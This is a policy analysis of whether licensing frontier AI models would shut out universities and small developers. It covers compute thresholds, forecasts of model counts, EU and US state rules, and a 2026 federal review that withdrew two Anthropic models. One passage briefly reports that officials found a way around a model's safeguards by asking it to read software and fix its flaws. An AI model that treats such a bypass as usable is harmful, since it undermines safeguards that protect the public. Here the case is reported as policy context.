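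From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he wrote that these licenses had gradually come to protect their holders' businesses, since only the holders could take part and their economic power became political power.

The FCC has to turn away applicants for radio licenses because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, but one company's AI model doesn't interfere with another's. Wheeler's preferred alternative is close to a standards-based license. He praised the FCC's technical standards for devices that emit radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet those standards, and they have not left the toy industry to a few incumbents.

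Supporters of licensing replied that a high threshold would exempt small developers. Kapoor and Narayanan granted that a compute threshold might be more feasible, but thought it too would work only for a few years.

### The largest training runs outside the big companies

The table shows large training runs by universities, nonprofits, public institutes and small companies. The figures for Trillion Labs, Liquid AI and Hugging Face come from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the training details for the model from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. The figure for Falcon-180B, a larger successor to Falcon, comes from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024). The other figures come from applying the usual formula to the developers' own parameter and token counts.

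| Developer | Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, a nonprofit | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Prime Intellect, a startup | INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Trillion Labs, a Korean startup | Tri-7B | 2025 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Liquid AI, a startup | LFM-2-2.6B | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% |
| Hugging Face, a company | SmolLM3-3B | 2025 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9% |
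| BigScience, a research collaboration | BLOOM | 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Ai2, a nonprofit | Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Arcee AI, a startup | Trinity Large | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center | Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

None of these developers would have needed a license at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26, so the supporters of licensing were right about current compute thresholds.

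Among universities and small labs, the Swiss came closest to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens and would have crossed it with about 24 trillion. The final run would have cost around $7 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is too much for an ordinary grant, but Switzerland owns a supercomputer. Ai2 could cross the threshold too. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models over five years. The computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 7 percent of that, and a run of 10^26 would cost nearly three quarters.

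By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, all of them companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta made 21 of the models. Mistral was probably the poorest of the 12.

If Congress had required a license at the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a developer could have reached it with about $110,000 worth of chip time and then faced an assumed compliance bill of $10 million. Seven of the ten models in the table took more compute than that. European regulators already use the same figure to decide whether a language model counts as general-purpose AI, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, but crossing it triggers documentation duties rather than a license requirement.

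Even so, most applicants would have been companies. Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the spring of 2024. Companies produced 71 of them, collaborations between universities and companies produced six, universities working alone produced two, and government institutions produced two.

Universities had largely left this field even though no license was required. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. "Notable" is Epoch AI's category, and a model can qualify by having a high training cost, so the comparison somewhat understates what universities do. But the cost of chips had already excluded them from the largest training runs.

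### More models above a fixed threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan's point about falling costs also applies to compute thresholds, because the same budget buys more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and 127 by 2024, plus another 94 that probably exceeded that level.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed higher thresholds. Its researchers first project the size of the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. They then look at how models since 2010 have been distributed in size below the largest one of their time. For each year, they draw as many simulated models from that distribution as they expect developers to release, and count how many exceed the threshold.

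If current trends continue, the researchers expect about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. These numbers depend heavily on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leader. For 2027, their cautious scenario gives about 10 models and their aggressive one about 80.

A second forecast divides developers' total projected training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns. It projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's forecast reaches almost the same number above 10^26 about a year earlier, at the start of 2028.

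Actual releases seem to have lagged behind. By July 2025, Epoch AI had published estimates above 10^26 for only three models: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. It gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true count may have been higher, but reaching ten by the end of the year would have required a rapid run of releases. One likely reason is that the leading companies were using much of their compute for experiments to find better training methods, as Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer.

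The forecast for 10^25 looks more realistic. The number of models would have to grow about 58 percent a year to go from 33 in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the European threshold in 2026, which would match or exceed that pace.

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which matters more for small labs than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 companies, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers, and some would surely be university consortia or companies with tens of millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. At the 10^26 threshold, 81 models would mean about 30 developers.

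A single research group would still be far from the threshold. Epoch AI assumes that the computing speed a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the $11 million of chip time needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would still cost more than $1 million nine years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" is therefore too short an estimate of when grant-funded academics would reach a compute threshold, though it may be about right for Ai2 and the Swiss.

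### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Congress could have avoided this growth by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. The number of models covered each year would then stay fairly stable, at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028 in the second forecast. Epoch AI's main scenario has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, compared with a historical median of three.

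Under this rule, small labs would be less likely to be kept out with each passing year. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while a lab with a fixed budget can buy only 30 percent more compute each year.

But a moving threshold would have started out stricter. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a tenth of the largest known run was 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon-180B, released that September, took more compute than that to train but well under 10^25 FLOP, so the Abu Dhabi institute would have needed a license only under the moving threshold.

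Then, in February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which by itself would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week later and took about 3.4 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate. It was one of the most capable models in the world, but it would have escaped the license because a competitor had used more compute. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a bigger one appears, so a moving threshold protects small labs but somewhat reduces safety. It also requires officials to know the size of the largest training run, which the leading companies often keep secret.

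### When the law names GPT-4 or face recognition

The framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would have affected small labs much sooner, because it covered any model like GPT-4. Repeating GPT-4's training run would have cost about $23 million in chips. But a developer who only wants to match GPT-4 benefits from better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Combined with the 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware, this would cut the chip cost of a GPT-4-level model to $1 million in 1.6 to 3.7 years.

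Renting the chips for the main training run of Ai2's Olmo 3 32B would have cost about $1.2 million, which fits that range. In December 2025, Ai2 released an improved reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Stanford HAI reports that it scores about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection of training data, though reasoning training must also have helped. An official would have had trouble arguing that Olmo 3.1 was less capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, even though results on several benchmarks don't show that it equals Grok 4 in general.

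Ai2 would then have needed a license, at an assumed cost of $10 million a year, eight times the chip bill. It could have afforded this, since its $152 million award provides about three times that much each year. A university group could easily have repeated Ai2's work using its published data and code, but could not have afforded the license. A license tied to GPT-4's capability would therefore have kept out university groups within about three years, as critics feared.

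The framework's other category is models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition, and it has no minimum size at all. A common design for a face-recognition network performs about 24 billion operations to process one photograph. Training takes about three times as many per photograph, as it does for language models. If a lab trains on 6 million photographs and goes through them 20 times, the total is

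3 × 24 billion × 6 million × 20 ≈ 9 × 10^18 operations

This is about a millionth of the European threshold, and would take an H100 about five hours and cost $10. A small network would use the chip less efficiently, but training it would still cost very little. Thousands of students and small companies could train such a model.

The senators probably did not mean to license coursework. They wrote about models used in high-risk situations, so a regulator could have limited the requirement to, for example, developers who sell face recognition to the police. But someone who publishes a model can't control who uses it, so a cautious university lawyer might have advised against publishing. Face recognition also carries a different kind of risk, because it can lead the police to arrest the wrong person, and testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would not prevent that.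 Howard's proposal to regulate uses makes more sense for these models, because the police department that buys the software can check how well it works on the people it will be used on.

### Research on other developers' models

Most academics who study language models download the weights of someone else's model rather than train a large one themselves. They examine how the model works inside, train it further, or test its safeguards. Paid access to a closed model allows little of this. If a license had made companies stop publishing weights, it could have harmed universities even if it didn't apply to them.

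Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the loss to universities and small labs would have been modest at first. Only a few models on Epoch AI's list had downloadable weights, among them Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100 chips can hold in memory, so many university groups could not have run it at full precision anyway and relied on smaller models. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues found in 2024, 38 were downloadable, and most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would also have stayed below the threshold.

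A licensing threshold set at GPT-4's capability would have covered many of the models researchers used by 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in October 2026. If every open developer had also waited the 12 months that Anderljung and colleagues suggest after an inconclusive assessment, outside researchers would have worked with models about a year and a half behind the leaders, and would have found flaws in them correspondingly late. People who defend computer networks would have had the same lag, but also an extra year to prepare before attackers could download each model.

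American researchers would have turned to Chinese models, as some small labs already do. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in Epoch AI's comparison. The startup Prime Intellect made its November 2025 model, INTELLECT-3, by further training a Z.ai model. Prime Intellect might have needed a license if the law counted it as the developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 from scratch, and hardly any academic project would come near that.

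Licensing might have improved researchers' access in some ways. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that this secrecy limits outsiders' ability to check safety claims. The secrecy arose without a licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues already wanted outside experts to examine models, so a regulator could have made access for qualified researchers a condition of the license. Universities would then have lost the freedom to download some weights but could have studied closed models that no company shows them today. This would have suited safety researchers with the right contacts better than a student with an unusual idea.

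### Exemptions, fast tracks and subsidies

The effect of an exemption for small companies depends on how the law measures size. An exemption based on staff or sales would have covered SSI, a billion-dollar company with ten employees and no revenue. An exemption for nonprofits would have left it unclear whether OpenAI qualified, because its parent organization was a nonprofit in 2023. Training compute is a better measure because large training runs require a lot of money.

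Exempting universities by name would be simple, but published weights are equally dangerous whoever publishes them. A better argument for exempting Ai2 is that its models trail the leaders, so they add little to what a criminal could already do. The same argument would have to cover a startup with the same model.

Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted the EU to revise its threshold and add a way for developers to rebut the presumption that a model above it is risky. A lab just over the threshold could benefit from this if the evidence is cheap to produce. But if the lab has to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests to show that it doesn't need a license, it will already have spent much of what getting a license would cost.

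The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies. This is easy to grant but saves little, because documentation is the cheapest part of compliance. A small lab would still have to find biologists and security engineers.

The Center for AI Policy's draft bill offered a fast track for systems that pose no major security risk, such as software for self-driving cars or fraud detection. This would have helped a startup with a large but specialized model, but not Ai2, whose models are general-purpose. Agency staff would also have had to read every application.

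A shortage of staff could easily delay licenses. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when it gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Each person would have had about one model to look after with the 33 models of mid-2025, but four or five with 165. Regulators tend to be quicker with applicants they know, as Carpenter and colleagues found for drugs, so a university applying for the first time would probably wait longest. A deadline would protect it better than a promise to act quickly. Congress could have provided that a small lab's application succeeds automatically after 60 days unless officials object, as drug applications once did.

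Subsidies would have worked for a few labs. If five labs each needed $10 million a year and the 12 companies on Epoch AI's list split the bill equally, each company would pay about $4 million a year, which Google could easily afford and Mistral could also afford. If a GPT-4-level rule covered a hundred small labs, the bill would be $1 billion a year, or $83 million per company, nearly three quarters of Mistral's seed round. The government could pay instead, but it would spend $10 million per lab to examine models that cost $1 million to train.

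Shared facilities would be a cheaper way to help. A national supercomputing center could employ one security team and one group of testers for all the universities that train models there. The Swiss trained Apertus at such a center. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish so much about their models that an auditor could start work without asking them for anything. But even with a subsidy, they could not have met a requirement to withdraw a model at short notice.

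## What do the rules in force since 2025 show?

Since August 2025, developers of very large AI models have had to follow safety rules in the European Union, and California added its own in January 2026. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, though both require much of the work that a licensed developer would have had to do. The US federal government has no licensing law either, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. In those cases, officials decided when a model could go on sale.

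| Rules | Models or companies covered | Power to stop a model | Entrants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP on the European market | Only after release | xAI, probably Mistral, and Thinking Machines by a small margin |
| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None | xAI |
| New York and Illinois | Developers above both of California's lines | None | xAI |
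| Federal review | Closed American models with leading hacking ability | None on paper, but officials have used export controls | Possibly xAI |

### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into detailed steps. A developer writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. It tests each model for four dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, and it reports on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023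 licensing proposal, helped draft the code, and most of that proposal's standards reappear in it.

Under a license, officials would read the report and then decide whether to allow the release. The code instead lets the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable and release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can later demand changes, have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

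The code also exempts a developer from its security commitments if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Those commitments include protection against theft, the item most likely to exceed the assumed $10 million compliance budget, so the exemption could be worth a lot to a company like Mistral that trails the leaders.

### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply, and it has to work out for itself how to show this "through other means," as the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it.

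The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several small developers such as the French startup Pleias. The small developers gave up little by signing, because the safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models.

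xAI signed only the safety chapter. It announced this on July 31, 2025, two days before the duties began to apply, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. The entrant with the worst safety grades among American companies thus accepted the part of the code that most resembles a license and objected to the rest.

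Meta declined to sign the code of practice, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed it by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thinking Machines, SSI, Reflection and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. The safety chapter would not yet have affected most of them, since they had no model clearly above the threshold.

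Signing the code doesn't prove that a company did what it requires. The code requires a safety framework, and Mistral had not published one by June 2026. Mistral may still have written one that outsiders cannot see, because the code has developers send the framework to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

### How much Europe has tested so far

The European duties have been lighter in practice than on paper, because the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline applies to Grok-3, Grok 4 and both Mistral Large models.

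Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, came too late for it. The model has 41 billion active parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published the number. Inkling, which is just above the threshold, came out in July 2026, 18 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Anyone in Europe can download it. If Thinking Machines agrees that Inkling is above the threshold, it owes the Commission the same evidence as OpenAI does, but providing it will be less convenient because Thinking Machines has not signed the code.

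Meta, an incumbent, is the best-known example of a company keeping a model out of Europe. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models there, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The act's duties for such models did not apply for another year, and Meta's complaint was largely about privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data. xAI kept Grok available in Europe, and Mistral, which is based in France, had no home market elsewhere. DeepSeek lost access to Italian users over privacy, which a safety license would not have changed.

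The European evidence about entrants covers only two or three companies and, for most of the period, rules without penalties. It does show that xAI and Mistral, the two entrants most likely to need a license at 10^25 FLOP, were willing to promise most of what such a license would require, though companies may promise more readily when nobody can yet fine them.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and New York's RAISE Act on December 19, according to *The new frontier* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed with its own law in mid-2026.

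California's law applies to a "frontier developer," a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

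New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This outcome standard was the closest any of the three states came to a licensing rule. The governor approved the bill only on condition that the legislature amend it, and by March 2026 the amended law closely matched California's, which contains no such ban. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

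Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts the maximum fine for a developer at $1 million in California, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2025, xAI was spending about $1 million in cash every 50 minutes. Bad publicity, or losing a customer that insists on legal compliance, would probably worry xAI more than the fine.

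The Illinois law adds independent audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with the same scope and definitions, and says they bring American regulation close to the EU's. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that they could become a de facto national standard. The duties are similar to the EU's, but the compute threshold is ten times higher, and small companies are exempt from most of the duties regardless of what models they train.

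Of the entrants with known models, only xAI has crossed 10^26 FLOP. It also meets the revenue test, because SpaceX is an affiliate and its income counts.

If SSI uses Nvidia's investment to start a training run above 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer in California that day. But as long as it chooses not to sell anything, it does not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states, even if investors value it at $32 billion. The revenue test, which was meant to protect poor companies, exempts it too.

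CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state lawmakers increasingly agree that developers should publish and follow written safety frameworks. The laws that passed largely required what the leading companies already did, so they are a weak test of whether regulation keeps newcomers out. xAI had to update its documents, but the states required nothing comparable of the others.

### The federal review that is voluntary on paper

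The federal government moved in the other direction in 2026, toward control over individual releases. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In May the Commerce Department's testing center extended its voluntary pre-release testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports analysts' view that business customers were starting to treat such an agreement as a sign that a supplier would last. That gives entrants a commercial reason to volunteer and puts those that haven't been invited at a disadvantage.

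On June 2 President Trump signed an order on the review of advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and lets the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

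The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners," whom it chooses with the government. The order doesn't limit the time between that sharing and a public release, so the whole wait could be longer than a month.

The order's test for which models are covered is secret, whereas a standards-based license would rest on published tests. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers. A newcomer could ask whether its model is covered, but it could not look up the answer while planning the model.

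### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after the order, Anthropic received a government directive about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the directive as an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company shut both models off for all customers to comply.

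The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments," because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but its claim about what developers can do is easy to believe, since testers regularly find ways around every company's safeguards.

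Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes a 2018 export-control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export license for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but it had never before used one to cut off all foreigners everywhere from a commercial AI model.

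Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company restored access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models had been unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic (2026) said it had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It also listed other models that could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese entrant Moonshot. The government had therefore made the incumbent's model unavailable while an entrant's model with the same demonstrated skill stayed available.

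OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on June 26 with a preview for a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 partners, each of which needed government approval. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described the process as sending over names and receiving feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want this to become "the long-term default," but saw it as the fastest way to a broad release. The administration cleared that release on July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

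Both companies had other models to sell during the delays. Anthropic's directive did not affect any of its older models. An entrant with a single model would have had no product for those 19 days, and its customers could have moved to a competitor within hours. The delays were short compared with the 12-month reviews that drug companies face. At the recent rate of improvement in compute efficiency, a 30-day delay lets a rival match the delayed model with about 8 percent less compute.

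### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework in early August and went over it with industry staff on August 4, but it has not published the text. Adam Conner was still asking in October which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Reporters have learned some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that neither "state-of-the-art model" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, and that several officials take part in the review instead of a single office. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

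That last condition would be hard on a small laboratory. OpenAI's researchers can keep using their previous model, but a company whose first strong model is under review may have nothing comparable for its own experiments. The security requirements would also be a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over many releases.

The White House framework exempts open models from government review. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that it asks only American developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them. His sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part.

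Most entrants therefore have nothing to submit. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are foreign. xAI is the most likely to come under review, but only if Grok catches up with the leading models at hacking. The review gives a newcomer a reason to publish its weights, whereas the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues could have made it wait a year before doing so. This helps entrants but is a bad incentive for safety, because nobody can recall published weights.

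The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models. An extension would affect Thinking Machines and Reflection much more than OpenAI.

Smaller laboratories have also objected to the secrecy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Those who were not invited to the August meeting did not learn what it covered, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start. Reflection had attended an earlier briefing on the planned order in May, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic,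 according to *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Reuters, 2026). So the administration did not shut entrants out altogether, but what they know about the rules depends on whether they are invited.

### Is this licensing?

The administration's June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defenses.

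Critics on the left and the right disagree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the president now controls what standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it. In this view, no single step amounts to a license, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Executives also told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

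Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion for the libertarian Cato Institute, which dislikes licensing of any kind. He considers the present system worse than an FDA for AI. A formal agency must base its decisions on specific risks, give reasons and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate privately over evidence that officials had described to it only verbally.

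The order and the directive to Anthropic are easier to reconcile than the Center for American Progress suggests by calling them a "stark contradiction." The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and the directive probably rested on the 2018 export law, which the order did not change. The review can therefore be legally voluntary even if the government has a compulsory power to back it up.

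In practice this comes close to a discretionary deployment license for a handful of closed models. Unlike with a real license, a company can legally release a model without asking, and officials have so far delayed models but not refused one for good. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Like Cato and Anthropic, it wants Congress to write the rules into law, with a right to go to court.

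Both known cases involved incumbents, because the government was looking for the strongest hacking ability and incumbents had it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie that exempting open models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. For now this protects newcomers, but it also means nobody knows how officials would treat a company they had never dealt with.

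xAI is the entrant most clearly involved, and its involvement was voluntary. It made a testing agreement, and that September it was also the only entrant to join Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in promising independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Entry since the rules began

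New companies have kept entering the market. No rule prevented Thinking Machines from releasing Inkling on July 15, 2026, a week after the administration cleared GPT-5.6. Wheatley (2026), in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*, explains that the company had an opening because Western companies were adopting cheap Chinese models and Meta had turned from its open Llama models toward closed ones.

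Investors have also funded newer laboratories. Humans&, founded by former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026. In March Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds models meant to predict how the physical world behaves. He based it in Paris, where the EU's duties had applied for seven months. Nvidia invested in SSI in July, after the government had withdrawn one company's models and delayed another's.

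Duties this light evidently do not stop a well-funded company from entering. But Humans& and AMI Labs had no model large enough to trigger the heavier duties when they raised their money, and SSI had not released a model. Only xAI has been subject to European and state safety duties as well as federal testing. It was already rich when they began, so its survival is little evidence of whether a poorer company would survive in the same position.

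None of these investors had to consider a regulator that could block a model before release. In the earlier investment rule, the European and state laws leave *p*, the probability of being allowed to sell the model, close to 1 and add almost nothing to the delay *t*. A license would have changed both numbers. The federal review could change them too, but investors have only two cases to judge by. Each lasted less than three weeks, and both involved companies with far more influence in Washington than a startup has.

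A closed model from SSI or Thinking Machines that matched the leading models at hacking would be a much better test. Officials would have to decide about a company that had never had a release reviewed and had no older frontier model to sell while it waited. Unless officials published the framework first, the company would also have no published rules to consult.
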